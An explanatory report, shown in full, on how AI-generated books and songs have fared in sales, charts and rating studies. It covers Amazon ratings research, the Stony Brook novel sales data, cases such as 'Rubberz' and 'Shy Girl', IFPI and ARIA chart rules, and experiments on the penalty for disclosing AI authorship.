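Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most books, so they used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in. Newer books have had less time to collect ratings, so the researchers recorded the number of ratings for 331,360 books in February 2026 and again in April, calculated how fast books of each age were gaining them, and projected each book's total at six years after release. In older data that included estimated sales, the correlation between the logarithms of sales and ratings was nearly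 0.4 a month after publication and about 0.6 after seven months. Ratings are therefore only a rough measure of a single book's sales, but they are more reliable for averages across thousands of books.

AI books had about 61% fewer projected ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower. They also had worse sales ranks, which don't depend on whether readers leave a rating.

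To find out why, Reimers and Waldfogel studied eight smaller subcategories, including women sleuths and US travel, where they could follow individual authors. They ran the detector on 9,120 books and compared AI books first with other authors' books and then with other books by the same author.

| Release year | Ratings of AI books compared with all other books | Compared with the same author's other books |
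|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% fewer | 35% fewer |
| 2024 | 84% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 2025 | 78% fewer | 29% fewer |

Most of the sales gap disappears when comparing books by the same author, so it largely reflects which authors use AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for established authors. Among established authors, the less successful ones used it more. The remaining gap of around 30% is the best estimate these data provide of AI's effect on the text itself. This estimate is uncertain because authors might use AI for quick side projects and write their more important books without it.

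The overall gap narrowed clearly between 2023 and 2025, but this does not show that AI systems were learning to write better. The larger change in the middle column could have come almost entirely from more successful authors taking up AI. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the smaller change in the right-hand column, from 35% to 29%, to better technology, because they found no significant sign that authors improved with practice. But that change is well within the statistical error of the two estimates.

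### What the influx did to the rankings

With more releases, the average book received fewer ratings, but the book at a given rank received more, as the model in the previous section allows. Reimers and Waldfogel ranked each month's new books in each category by projected ratings, then compared fast-growing categories with slow-growing ones. Beyond about 600th place, doubling the number of releases went with about 2.3 times as many ratings at the same rank, an elasticity of roughly 1.2. There was no measurable change among the top 200.

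An author thus needed more readers than before to rank as the month's 700th most popular new travel writer, but the number needed to reach the top 200 hardly changed. A bestseller list is much closer to the top 200. So by the end of 2025 the influx had changed the middle of the market a great deal but had not measurably increased the number of readers needed for a hit.

Reimers and Waldfogel's view of how much readers gain from AI has changed between versions of their paper. They measure the gain as consumer surplus, the value buyers get from books beyond the price they pay. In January 2026, before using an AI detector, they estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by "a quarter to a half". In May, they compared all the books released in 2025 with only the human-written ones and put the gain at 7.2%, or between 3.2% and 9.8% under other assumptions about how readily readers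 switch between books. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), describes the gain as "only modestly" positive. Its title replaces "quality", used in earlier versions, with "usage", which better describes a count of ratings.

Any gain in consumer surplus comes from the larger number of books. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the paper, includes a scenario in which authors released no more books than before, but at the lower average quality of the AI years. In that scenario, consumer surplus fell by 13%.

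### Daily sales of 14,419 novels

One of the five largest publishers gave the Stony Brook team a daily record of copies sold, prices and Amazon sales ranks up to the end of June 2026. The team took self-published fiction released from January 2023 onwards, dropped every title whose sales rank never got better than 1.5 million, and drew a random sample balanced by genre and release date. None of the novels in the sample had a statement on whether they contained AI text.

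To compare new and old novels fairly, the team counted sales in a launch window, from the first preorder to 90 days after release. The table shows the AI novels' share of titles, copies and revenue in that window at different thresholds. The last column, calculated from the other figures, compares the average AI novel with the average novel below the threshold.

| AI text in the novel | Titles | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Copies per title, compared with the rest |
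|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 3,586 | 24.9% | 16.1% | 15.2% | 58% |
| Over 25% | 2,880 | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 55% |
| Over 50% | 2,168 | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 49% |

AI novels had a smaller share of sales than of titles at every threshold for how much AI text a novel had to contain to count as AI, and they did worse at higher thresholds. They made up 10% of the top 5% of novels by launch sales, half their share of all titles. Rogelberg reports that nearly 1,000 of the novels were more than 90% AI text.

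AI's share of titles also depends on which titles are counted. It was 20% among these novels but 53% among all ebooks released in 2025. The difference is partly because the novels include earlier releases and exclude nonfiction, where AI is common. The novel figure also excludes books that never reached a sales rank of 1.5 million, and AI books are more likely than others to have almost no buyers. Saturation is therefore much higher among all books listed on Amazon than among the books people buy there.

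Some AI novels still sold very well. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, a summary for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that one sold more than 80,000 copies and brought in $643,000 in a year, and that eight novels by a single author brought in $1.7 million. Original phrasing does not seem to be what attracts buyers in this market. Krass reports that the research team searched the most successful novels for rare phrases that appear in a handful of existing books. Such phrases made up 45% of the text in the top 50 AI novels, compared with about 38% in the top 50 novels without AI text and 19% in a set of novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

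### Growth that starts from an empty shelf

Rogelberg and Krass both report that the number of books on the market grew faster than revenue. The number of novels with sales in a given quarter rose 19.2-fold over the study period, while quarterly revenue rose 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by 54%. The catalogue as a whole grew 38-fold.

Much of this growth comes from the design of the sample. It excludes books released before January 2023, so it starts with the roughly 380 novels released in the first quarter and covers thirteen quarters of releases by March 2026. If authors had published the same number of novels every quarter, the sample would still have grown 13-fold. The remaining factor of about 2.9 reflects an increase in releases per quarter.

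Revenue per novel would fall too. Suppose every novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $400 in each later quarter, the same number of novels is released every quarter, and readers and prices never change. In the first quarter, the average novel on sale earns $1,000. In the thirteenth, one novel in thirteen is new, so the average is (1,000 + 12 × 400) / 13, or about $446. The number of selling novels has risen 13-fold and total revenue only 5.8-fold, so revenue per novel has fallen by 55%, almost exactly the fall in the real data. In this example, the fall happens entirely because the average novel on sale is older, without any crowding out.

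The launch windows correct this problem by comparing a novel's first 90 days in 2023 with another novel's first 90 days in 2026. Revenue per title still fell in six of the eight genres, and it fell among novels with no AI text. This is the team's best evidence of dilution, the spreading of readers' money over more books. The decline among novels with no AI text also rules out poorly selling AI novels alone dragging down the average.

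Launch-window data can't establish why human-written novels earned less. The team point out that revenue did not fall in fantasy and horror, the genre where AI novels appeared last and were least common, which is evidence against a market-wide decline. But that is one genre out of eight, and genres differ in other ways. Four of the eight are kinds of romance, and together they make up about 60% of the sample. Jane Friedman reports in her newsletter that romance has lost some of its share of the US Kindle market. A shift in readers' tastes away from romance would lower revenue per title in half of the genres even without AI novels.

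The sample's starting point also affects the results for top-ranked books. Within each genre, the team ranked the sampled novels by their Amazon sales rank and called the best 25 the Top-25. By the end of the study, 31% of the novels newly entering these lists had substantial AI text. The lists cover only sampled novels, so this figure does not measure AI's share of Amazon's own bestseller charts. They leave out novels from before 2023, almost all novels from traditional publishers, and every self-published novel that the team did not draw. If the sample held one in twenty eligible novels, its 25th-ranked book would rank around 500th among all eligible novels.

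In the early quarters the lists were hardly selective. Science fiction makes up 3.1% of the sample, so if the mix of genres was the same from the start, only about 12 of the first 380 novels were science fiction, and all of them would have been in the Top-25. As more novels entered the sample, older ones were bound to lose their places. It is also better to compare the 31% with the AI share of novels released at the end of the study than with the 20% average for the whole period, because that average includes early 2023, when AI novels were rare.

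The team also found that novels without AI text held about 88% of Top-25 places where AI novels were scarcest and 63% where they were most common. Shares have to add up to 100%, so human-written novels would lose share wherever AI novels sold at all, even if sales of human-written novels stayed the same.

### Stable output and falling revenue

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that human-written books held steady, while the Stony Brook team concludes that they lost money, but the two findings are partly about different quantities. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of books without detected AI stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 million a year. Authors who had published before 2023 released more books than before, but their output of non-AI books was stable, so the additional books contained AI. These counts don't measure what each book earned, and total income could fall even if the number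 of books stayed the same.

That doesn't remove the conflict completely, because Reimers and Waldfogel also found that ratings per human-written book were roughly constant. The studies' different averaging methods could contribute to the remaining conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged logarithms, which gives a 50% loss the same weight whether it happens to an obscure book or a hit. The Stony Brook team averaged dollars, so hits dominate their result. A loss concentrated among successful novels would therefore be obvious in the Stony Brook result but barely visible in Reimers and Waldfogel's. For example, if nine novels earn $100 each and a tenth novel's revenue falls from $10,000 to $5,000, average revenue falls by 46%, from $1,090 to $590, but the average based on logarithms falls by only 7%.

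The studies also differ in the books and periods they cover. Reimers and Waldfogel included books on subjects from law to cookery, even titles that nobody bought, and had three years of data from before the influx. The Stony Brook novels are all genre fiction that sold at least occasionally, and the series starts after ChatGPT's release, so it has no earlier data for comparison. Human-written romance could have lost revenue while human-written books overall did not.

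If Amazon is right that releases grew more slowly, the finding that human output stayed stable may be wrong. Suppose releases grew by only half between 2022 and 2025, and 52.7% of the 2025 books contained AI text. The number of human-written books would then be 1.5 × 0.473, or about 71% of its 2022 level. That drop would mean that some authors had stopped writing without AI, either because they quit writing or because they switched to using AI.

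### Which effects the sales records can identify

The records show that rival books multiplied, but not how many sales they took from any particular human-written novel. The fall in launch revenue is consistent with a competition effect. Dhillon told Rogelberg that human authors are "likely to get squeezed" by the increased competition, and Chakrabarty suggested that AI titles push human authors' books out of Amazon's lists of related titles. That explanation is untested because the team could not observe Amazon's recommendations or advertising. The evidence of a competition effect is weaker still for the top-ranked books, since Reimers and Waldfogel found no measurable change among the top 200.

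A change in readers' attitudes could cause the same fall in revenue. If readers had grown tired of formulaic romance, or wary of unknown authors because any of them might be an AI, human-written novels would earn less even if no sales went to AI novels instead. Amazon does not show customers which books contain AI text, so we can't tell from the sales records what buyers believed about a book's author.

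Distortions in the counts are equally hard to detect. The larger study uses ratings as its main measure, and Friedman lists buying or trading reviews among the common reasons Amazon closes an author's account. The sales data combine purchases with borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, and neither team could check whether an account belonged to a reader.

The effects of Amazon's upload limits might be the easiest to measure, although neither team tried. The limits began in autumn 2023 at three titles a day, and Friedman reports a newer limit of two titles per format per week. A sudden limit reduces the number of new competing books on a known date, mostly in genres where a few people publish dozens of books a year. If human-written novels in those genres then earned more at launch, while novels in other genres did not, reduced competition would be the likely reason.

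## Case reports: AI songs and novels on the charts, and the rules that followed

Sales totals cannot reveal what buyers believed about a particular book's author, but the history of a single work sometimes can. Since 2025, songs made largely with AI have reached several charts, including the Billboard Hot 100. Two self-published novels that some readers and reporters suspect of containing AI text have also attracted major publishers. These are the main cases up to early December 2026:

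| Work | Best reported chart place | Reported sales or use | What AI contributed | What the audience knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let Go, Let Go", Xania Monet | No. 3, Billboard Hot Gospel Songs | None reported | Music, but not lyrics | Unclear |
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | No. 1, Billboard Country Digital Song Sales | About 2,500 downloads for first place | Uncertain, though Billboard calls it an AI act | Artist profiles did not mention AI |
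| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin | No. 58, Billboard Hot 100 | None reported | Probably most of the recording | Many suspected AI, but the singer denied it |
| "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?", Meomuru | No. 1, Melon Top 100 (South Korea) | None reported | Melody, arrangement and vocals | Unclear |
| *Daggermouth*, H. M. Wolfe | No list named | 30,000 copies and 22.3 million subscription page reads | Disputed; the author denies using AI | No AI use disclosed |
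| *Shy Girl*, Mia Ballard | No list named | About 1,800 UK print copies | Disputed; the author denies using AI | Suspicion spread after publication |

### How few sales a chart place can take

"Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart for two weeks in November 2025. The chart counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy. About 2,500 downloads were enough for first place, according to figures from the data company Luminate quoted in Particle.news' *AI-Made 'Walk My Walk' Holds No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Sales*. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) reports that a song needs about 1,000 to appear on the chart.

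The 2,500 downloads cost about $3,200 at a typical price of $1.29 each, so first place could reflect a small group of devoted fans as easily as wide popularity. The song's Spotify plays are better evidence that people liked it. Good Morning America's *AI-generated country song topping Billboard's Country Digital* reports more than 3 million in under a month.

Xania Monet, another AI act, reached the Billboard charts before Breaking Rust, in September. Telisha Jones wrote the lyrics and made the music mainly with the app Suno, according to *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts*. By early November, Billboard had counted at least six charting songs by AI acts or made with AI assistance, and warned that the true number "could be higher" (Moderelli, 2025, *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart*). An AI song that nobody recognised might have charted even earlier, so the date of the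 first known case is only the latest possible date for the milestone.

A year later, an AI-made ballad topped a much more competitive chart. The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) reports that "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?" spent three consecutive days at No. 1 on Melon, a major South Korean music service, ahead of new releases by idol groups with large fan bases. Two experienced ballad producers, Lee Seok-min and Choi Sung-hyuk, devised the lyrics and the overall direction and used AI for the rest.

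The Melon result is good evidence that listeners will choose an AI-made melody and voice over those of professional rivals, but weaker evidence of what an AI system can do without two professionals directing it. The song was popular as background music for short videos before it charted, so it may have benefited from the kind of luck and imitation that Salganik and colleagues found in the Music Lab.

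### A Hot 100 hit that its singer said was human

Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper from the group Shoreline Mafia, released "Rubberz" on June 5, 2026. Commenters immediately accused him of using AI to make the song's synth-pop vocals, and he denied it, according to XXL's *Fenix Flexin's Viral Song 'Rubberz' Has People Convinced It's AI*. The song still rose to No. 58 on the Hot 100.

The producer Medasin presented evidence against Flexin. He showed that the music generator Treblo, formerly called Sonauto, could easily reproduce the song's vocal style and kept reusing phrases from its lyrics. He also found "Sonauto" in the name of one of the song's audio files. Flexin responded by posting the stems, the separate recordings of voice and instruments that a producer normally mixes into a song. Medasin then demonstrated that software can split any finished track into stems.

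In early August, Treblo released a tool for recognising its own output. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reports that the tool labelled the song "Very likely Treblo" when it was uploaded. Treblo says the tool's false positive rate is less than 1 in 10,000. According to Catlin's *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With* (2026), Flexin wrote days later that he had never denied using AI and had denied only that it had any part in the recording process.

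This evidence makes it very likely that Treblo generated much of the song, but it does not show how much Flexin added. Medasin believes Flexin recorded his own voice over Treblo's output. The case also falls short of the Expert Survey's music milestone, which requires a song good enough for the Top 40. Flexin's existing fans and the argument over the song's origin may have helped it chart.

A check of the Hot 100 for AI songs in June that relied on artists' own statements would have missed "Rubberz". Songs with a smaller AI contribution are even easier to miss. The rapper Tyga said he had used AI on his album *$tarface* but had written and sung it himself, and Charli XCX's producers used an AI plug-in on one of her songs. The date of the first "AI hit" therefore depends on how much AI a song must use to count as one.

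### Two novels with disputed authorship

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette's UK division republished it in November, and its American division planned a US edition for May 2026. The book had good early reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads, according to The Washington Times (2026). Author Media's *The Anti AI Jihad Has Begun* (2026) calls it a bestseller without naming a list. The UK edition sold only about 1,800 print copies, not counting Ballard's earlier self-published sales.

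In January 2026, readers began complaining online about repetitive phrasing and strange metaphors in *Shy Girl*. Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, ran the text through the company's detector, which returned 78%. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* reports this as the share of the text that AI generated, but Author Media reports it as the likelihood that AI was used to generate the text. A 78% likelihood would leave roughly a one in five chance that a person wrote the book. The Week's version is more plausible, since the Stony Brook team also used Pangram to measure shares of text.

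Hachette withdrew the novel in March, a day after the *New York Times* presented its own evidence. Ballard denies using AI and says someone she hired to edit the self-published version used it. Because Hachette cancelled the US edition, there is no way to know how it would have sold.

*Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance that H. M. Wolfe self-published in December 2025, was much more successful. Pan Macmillan's *Tor Bramble have acquired the phenomenal indie author H. M. Wolfe* reports 30,000 copies sold and 22.3 million pages read through Kindle Unlimited. Those pages equal about 45,000 complete readings if Amazon counts the book as 500 pages. Pan Macmillan acquired the English-language rights and sold the US rights in a seven-figure auction.

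Will Oremus then suggested in *The Atlantic* that Wolfe had used AI. His evidence was detection software, a study and some stock phrases in the text. Nathan Bransford, a former literary agent, called the article "deeply irresponsible" because such software is often wrong. He also commented on "who gets the benefit of the doubt" (Bransford, 2026). The UK hardback came out in June as planned.

If Oremus is right, *Daggermouth* is one of the most successful AI-assisted novels so far, but if Wolfe's denial is true, its success is human and isn't evidence about AI. The sales figures can't show who is right because they are the same in either case. Neither novel is clear evidence that work made with AI has reached the *New York Times* list.

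Suspected AI use can also stop a book before publication. Bransford reported in July 2026 that literary agents had called off the sale of a book that the publisher Minotaur had won at auction, because they were "no longer able to authenticate" that a person wrote it. After the *Shy Girl* cancellation, Bransford (2026) pointed out in *Publishers are unprepared for A.I. fiction (This week in books)* that publishers have few ways to check, since they rely largely on authors' word.

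### Half of uploads, a few percent of listening

The best public figures on AI music come from Deezer, a Paris-based streaming service with its own AI detector. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports that fully AI-generated tracks rose from 44% of new uploads in April 2026 to more than 50% in June. In October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day. Writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) says these tracks exceeded half of uploads "on peak days", so the average share may be somewhat lower.

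How saturated Deezer looks depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | AI share |
|---|---|
| New tracks per day, mid-2026 | About 50% |
| Tracks in the catalogue, counting only AI tracks identified in 2025 | About 11% (13.4 million of 120 million) |
| Streams | 1–3% |
| New subscribers with at least one AI track in their library, October 2026 | 57% |

Human-made tracks get at least 32 times as many streams as AI tracks, but that ratio doesn't measure how much listeners prefer human-made music when offered both. New uploads compete with decades of older recordings, almost all by people. If tracks from the past year received a fifth of all streams, and all AI tracks were that recent, AI tracks would get 5–15% of new-music streams, still far below half.

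Deezer's policy also lowers the figure, because the service excludes these tracks from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Without a comparison service that recommends AI and human-made tracks on equal terms, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the policy and how much from listeners' preferences. The stream count is also unreliable, since Deezer classed up to 85% of AI-track streams in 2025 as fraudulent.

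The library figure comes from more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) contrasts it with a survey in which 74% of music streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users were wrong to think so. But 57% of people would have at least one AI track even if only about one song in 600 were AI-generated, assuming libraries of 500 songs with the AI songs spread at random.

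AI music therefore makes up a much larger share of Deezer's uploads than of its listening, even though many people have come across some of it. The upload share doesn't show how much competition a chart hit faces, because most of the new tracks attract hardly any listeners. AI's share of the catalogue could soon fall even if demand doesn't change, because Deezer plans to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months.

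### What the new rules exclude

Deezer introduced an early restriction on AI music in 2025, when it began excluding such tracks from its recommendations. Paste Magazine reports that Bandcamp has since banned AI-generated tracks and that Tidal pays no royalties for them. In January 2026, Sweden's official chart barred "Jag vet, du är inte min" by the AI artist Jacub on the grounds that it was mainly AI-generated.

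On July 29, a group of record companies that included Universal, Sony and Warner called for limits on AI songs in charts worldwide. Some headlines described this as a ban, but the companies would still admit a song that people had mainly created, if its makers used a licensed AI tool and its streams were genuine. The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, the record companies' global organisation, began applying the policy the next day. IFPI (2026) tells charts to leave out a recording made with generative AI if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of six criteria:

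- The AI services used are authorised and lawful.
- The recording is "substantially human made".
- It raises no concerns about manipulation.
- It complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights.
- Its release does not breach the AI service's terms.
- Streaming services and similar outlets indicate the AI use to consumers, as any applicable laws or industry standards require.

Only one of these criteria concerns how much people contributed. A song could be excluded because the singer generated one backing harmony with an unlicensed service, even if the singer wrote and performed everything else. Exclusion therefore does not show that AI made most of a song.

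IFPI has applied the criteria to the charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is working to extend them to more than 20 other charts, including the main ones in Germany, France, Sweden and South Korea. Neither Billboard nor the UK's official chart is on its list, so the criteria do not stop an AI song from reaching the US Top 40.

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026) announced that wholly AI-generated tracks would be ineligible for its charts, starting with the chart dated August 31. Recordings that use AI "in a supporting role" would remain eligible. The announcement came while a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums was in the news, according to *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, an Associated Press report carried by I-100.

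The Australian rule may exclude more than "wholly" AI-generated recordings. ARIA separates AI-generated from AI-assisted recordings using the definitions in a labelling standard that music organisations announced on July 10. Steve Canfield, a former composer, explains in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) that a track gets the "AI-generated" label if a model produced its lead vocal or a key instrumental part, even if people made the rest. If ARIA applies this definition literally, a recording with an AI-generated lead vocal would be ineligible even if its producer played every instrument.

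Books have no comparable set of chart rules, although Amazon limits how many titles an author can upload. The rules for registering songs, which determine who receives royalties, draw yet another line:

| Rule | What it excludes or limits | Partial AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer recommendations | Tracks detected as fully AI-generated; users can still search for them | Outside the rule |
| IFPI chart criteria | Recordings suspected of failing any of the six criteria | Allowed if "substantially human made" and the other criteria are met |
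| ARIA Charts and ARIA Awards | AI-generated recordings | Allowed in a supporting role |
| Amazon's self-publishing limit | More than two titles per format per week | Same limit for every book |
| North American songwriters' societies ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN | Registration of fully AI-generated works | Allowed |
| Korea Music Copyright Association | Registration of AI-assisted music | Excluded |

ARIA's rule also applies to its prizes, because a recording that ARIA finds ineligible for the charts cannot win an ARIA Award. Literary prizes also face the problem of AI-generated entries. *A literary A.I. scandal arrives (This week in books)* (Bransford, 2026) notes that in May 2026 the *New York Times* asked whether a story that had just won a prize was AI-generated.

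### Whether anyone can enforce "human made"

The record industry defends the rules partly on grounds of fairness. Victoria Oakley, IFPI's chief executive, argues that charts celebrate human artistry and should exclude tracks from systems that are "ripping off artists and their music". Companies trained many of these systems on recordings without permission, so a chart place could reward the use of artists' work against them. Excluding tracks with manipulated streams also keeps other performers from losing places to songs that few people actually played.

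These are good reasons for deciding whom to honour, but they conflict with using a chart as a measurement. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said that the charts would remain "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes". If Australians play an AI-generated song more than any other, a chart that omits it no longer measures what they consume.

Canfield objects that nobody can check whether a song is human-made. A detector can find acoustic traces of AI in a recording, but a chord progression or a verse has none. The July labelling standard leaves out lyrics and composition. Jacub's team defended their song by pointing to the people who had written it, and Sweden's chart compilers had no detector to test that claim. IFPI also gives no threshold for "substantially", which may leave each chart to set its own, as Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music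 to qualify for official charts* notes.

The objection is strong for songs that AI writes and people perform, but much weaker for fully generated recordings, which Deezer already detects in large numbers. At the false positive rate that Treblo gives for its own tool, checking 100 human-made songs would carry about a 1% chance of a false accusation. Billboard uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks on its charts, according to Canfield. A chart could therefore enforce a ban on fully synthetic recordings reasonably well, but it would miss AI-written songs with human singers.

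### Why exclusion makes a chart milestone uninformative

"Did You Dream of Being an Adult?" reached No. 1 on Melon but would probably be ineligible for the ARIA Charts because AI produced its vocals. Someone who looked only at a chart with Australia's rule couldn't tell this popular song from an AI song that nobody liked, because neither would appear.

Some invented probabilities show how much information a rule like this removes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems can already produce hit songs. The chance of an AI hit within a year is 60% if they can and 5%, through luck or publicity, if they can't. On a chart open to AI songs, a year without an AI hit should lower the observer's estimate from 50% to about 30%. If the chart excludes nine out of ten AI hits, regardless of how good the system is, a year without one should lower the estimate only to about 49%,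 and if it excludes all of them, the estimate should stay at 50%.

If an AI song became a hit despite the rule and was later identified, it would still raise the estimate in this example to about 92%, as it would on an open chart. But excluding AI songs gives artists a reason to hide their use of AI, as Flexin did even without such a rule. Lost income is another reason to hide it. The producers of the Melon hit receive no songwriting royalties because they cannot register the song in South Korea.

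Chart publishers can also revoke a song's chart position after the fact. ARIA can remove a recording from past charts, change the positions of other songs and ask for the return of a No. 1 award. It may also refuse to accept a song for its sales survey, in which case its charts would have no entry for the song to restore.

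## Rating studies and surveys: labels, detection and familiarity

Chart records rarely show what listeners believed about a song's origin. In rating studies, researchers can control that belief by hiding who made a work, naming the maker truthfully, or naming the wrong one. Whether audiences have changed depends on three separate quantities: how much people like a work when they think a person made it, how much less they like it when they think AI made it, and how often they suspect AI when nobody tells them who made it.

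A simple formula connects these quantities. If a story scores B from readers who assume a human author, D is the disclosure penalty (the drop in a work's rating when people learn or come to believe that AI made it), and a share s of readers suspect AI, the average score of the unlabelled story is

B − sD

Suppose B is 7 out of 10 and D is 0.5. If the share of readers who suspect AI rises from 20% to 60%, the score falls from 6.9 to 6.7, although the text and the penalty haven't changed. This is an audience effect, and it would lower a human author's score by the same amount if readers suspected AI just as often. The formula assumes that suspecting AI has the same effect as reading a label.

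### Expert and general readers disagree about the same excerpts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI prose with the work of writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. The writers and the models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, without labels, and chose which was better written or closer to the author's style.

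The readers were 28 people with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers. In one version of the test, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers. In the other, they fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI chosen |
|---|---|---|
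| MFA-trained, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| MFA-trained, closeness to style | 29% | 74% |
| General, closeness to style | 51% | 80% |

The figures for prompted AI are calculated from the published odds ratios, which make the experts' preference look stronger than it was. For writing quality, the experts chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one. Chakrabarty and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 0.13 and describe it as roughly an eightfold preference for human prose. Their ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds, (p / (1 − p))², where p is the probability of choosing the AI excerpt.

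The same prompted models lost to professionals when experts judged the excerpts and beat them when general readers did. The experts had also written the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they may share a taste that their programmes teach. They agreed with one another moderately well about the quality of prompted excerpts (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), while general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08).

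Experts disliked prompted AI text more when detection software recognised it more easily. Pangram's detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés and other measurable quirks of style explained about 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' dislike, and fine-tuning removed most of these quirks. General readers did not rate detectable text lower, whether it was prompted or fine-tuned.

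Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author, so people who sell books on Amazon can afford this method. The studies of Amazon sales relied on Pangram's detector, which might have classified a novel written this way as human. However, a 450-word excerpt is weak evidence about a whole novel, which has to sustain a plot for hundreds of pages.

### People tend to think a person made what they like

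People usually like something less when they know or suspect that AI made it, but that belief could be either a cause or a result of the dislike. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 Americans two advertisements for the same phone, one made by people and one by AI. Without labels, 59.1% preferred the AI version. The researchers then asked which one AI had made, and 58.4% answered correctly.

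Of the people who mistook the AI advertisement for the human one, 71.5% had chosen it, compared with 50.3% of those who identified it correctly. Meguellati and colleagues call this difference of 21.2 percentage points a "detection penalty". They argue that AI won despite the penalty, because 50.3% is higher than the 40.9% of all participants who chose the human advertisement. The fairer comparison is within the group that identified the AI advertisement, which split almost evenly, with 235 people choosing it and 232 choosing the human one.

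The 21.2-point gap doesn't show that detection lowers preference. The study didn't control who knew the origin, and participants guessed it only after choosing. Liking the AI advertisement may have led some of them to guess that a person made it.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found a gap of almost the same size in a much larger sample. They analysed a 2024 online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant was right 60% of the time. Participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to say a person had made a picture if they had named it as their favourite, after adjustment for differences between people and between pictures. The gap appeared for every picture, whether AI or a person had made it.

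Participants in that test named their favourite last, so believing that a person made a picture could have made them like it more. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale was associated with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of guessing that a person wrote the poem. Because the ratings came first, it is more plausible that people treat enjoyment as a clue to authorship, although readers may have started to suspect who wrote a poem while reading it.

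Causation could run in both directions at once, which complicates tests of whether people can spot AI work. If people assume that good work is human, more of them will mistake AI art for human art as it improves, even if they notice its typical flaws as well as before.

### The penalty when researchers assign the label

When labels are randomly assigned, participants read the same text and only the stated author differs, so a difference in average ratings can be attributed to the label. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest series of such studies, with 16 experiments and about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Disclosing AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Michigan Ross, Berg's business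 school.

Changing the story's point of view, giving the AI a name and a personality, or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably shrink the penalty. The penalty also appeared when prize-winning short stories by human authors carried the AI label, so it doesn't depend on weak AI prose. Participants saw AI-labelled writing as less authentic, and this perception statistically accounted for the lower ratings in every experiment that measured it.

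In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. Their 254 participants read a story of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author line. The average rating out of seven was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author line.

This result is compatible with both the penalty in the larger series and no penalty. A 6.2% penalty on 4.72 would be about 0.29 points, and the observed gap was 0.20. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly a 0.64-point penalty to a 0.24-point advantage for the AI label.

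The label did change what readers assumed about effort. They estimated that the story took 148 minutes to write if a person was named as the author, and 6 minutes if Claude was. The main analysis excluded the roughly 14% of recruits who could not correctly recall the author information minutes after seeing it. A label in a shop might matter less than one in an experiment because many buyers would not notice it.

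A lower rating may also cost an author little money. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the first part of a story by GPT-4. Half believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from ChatGPT. The researchers then offered them the ending in exchange for part of a 50-cent bonus or a few minutes of typing.

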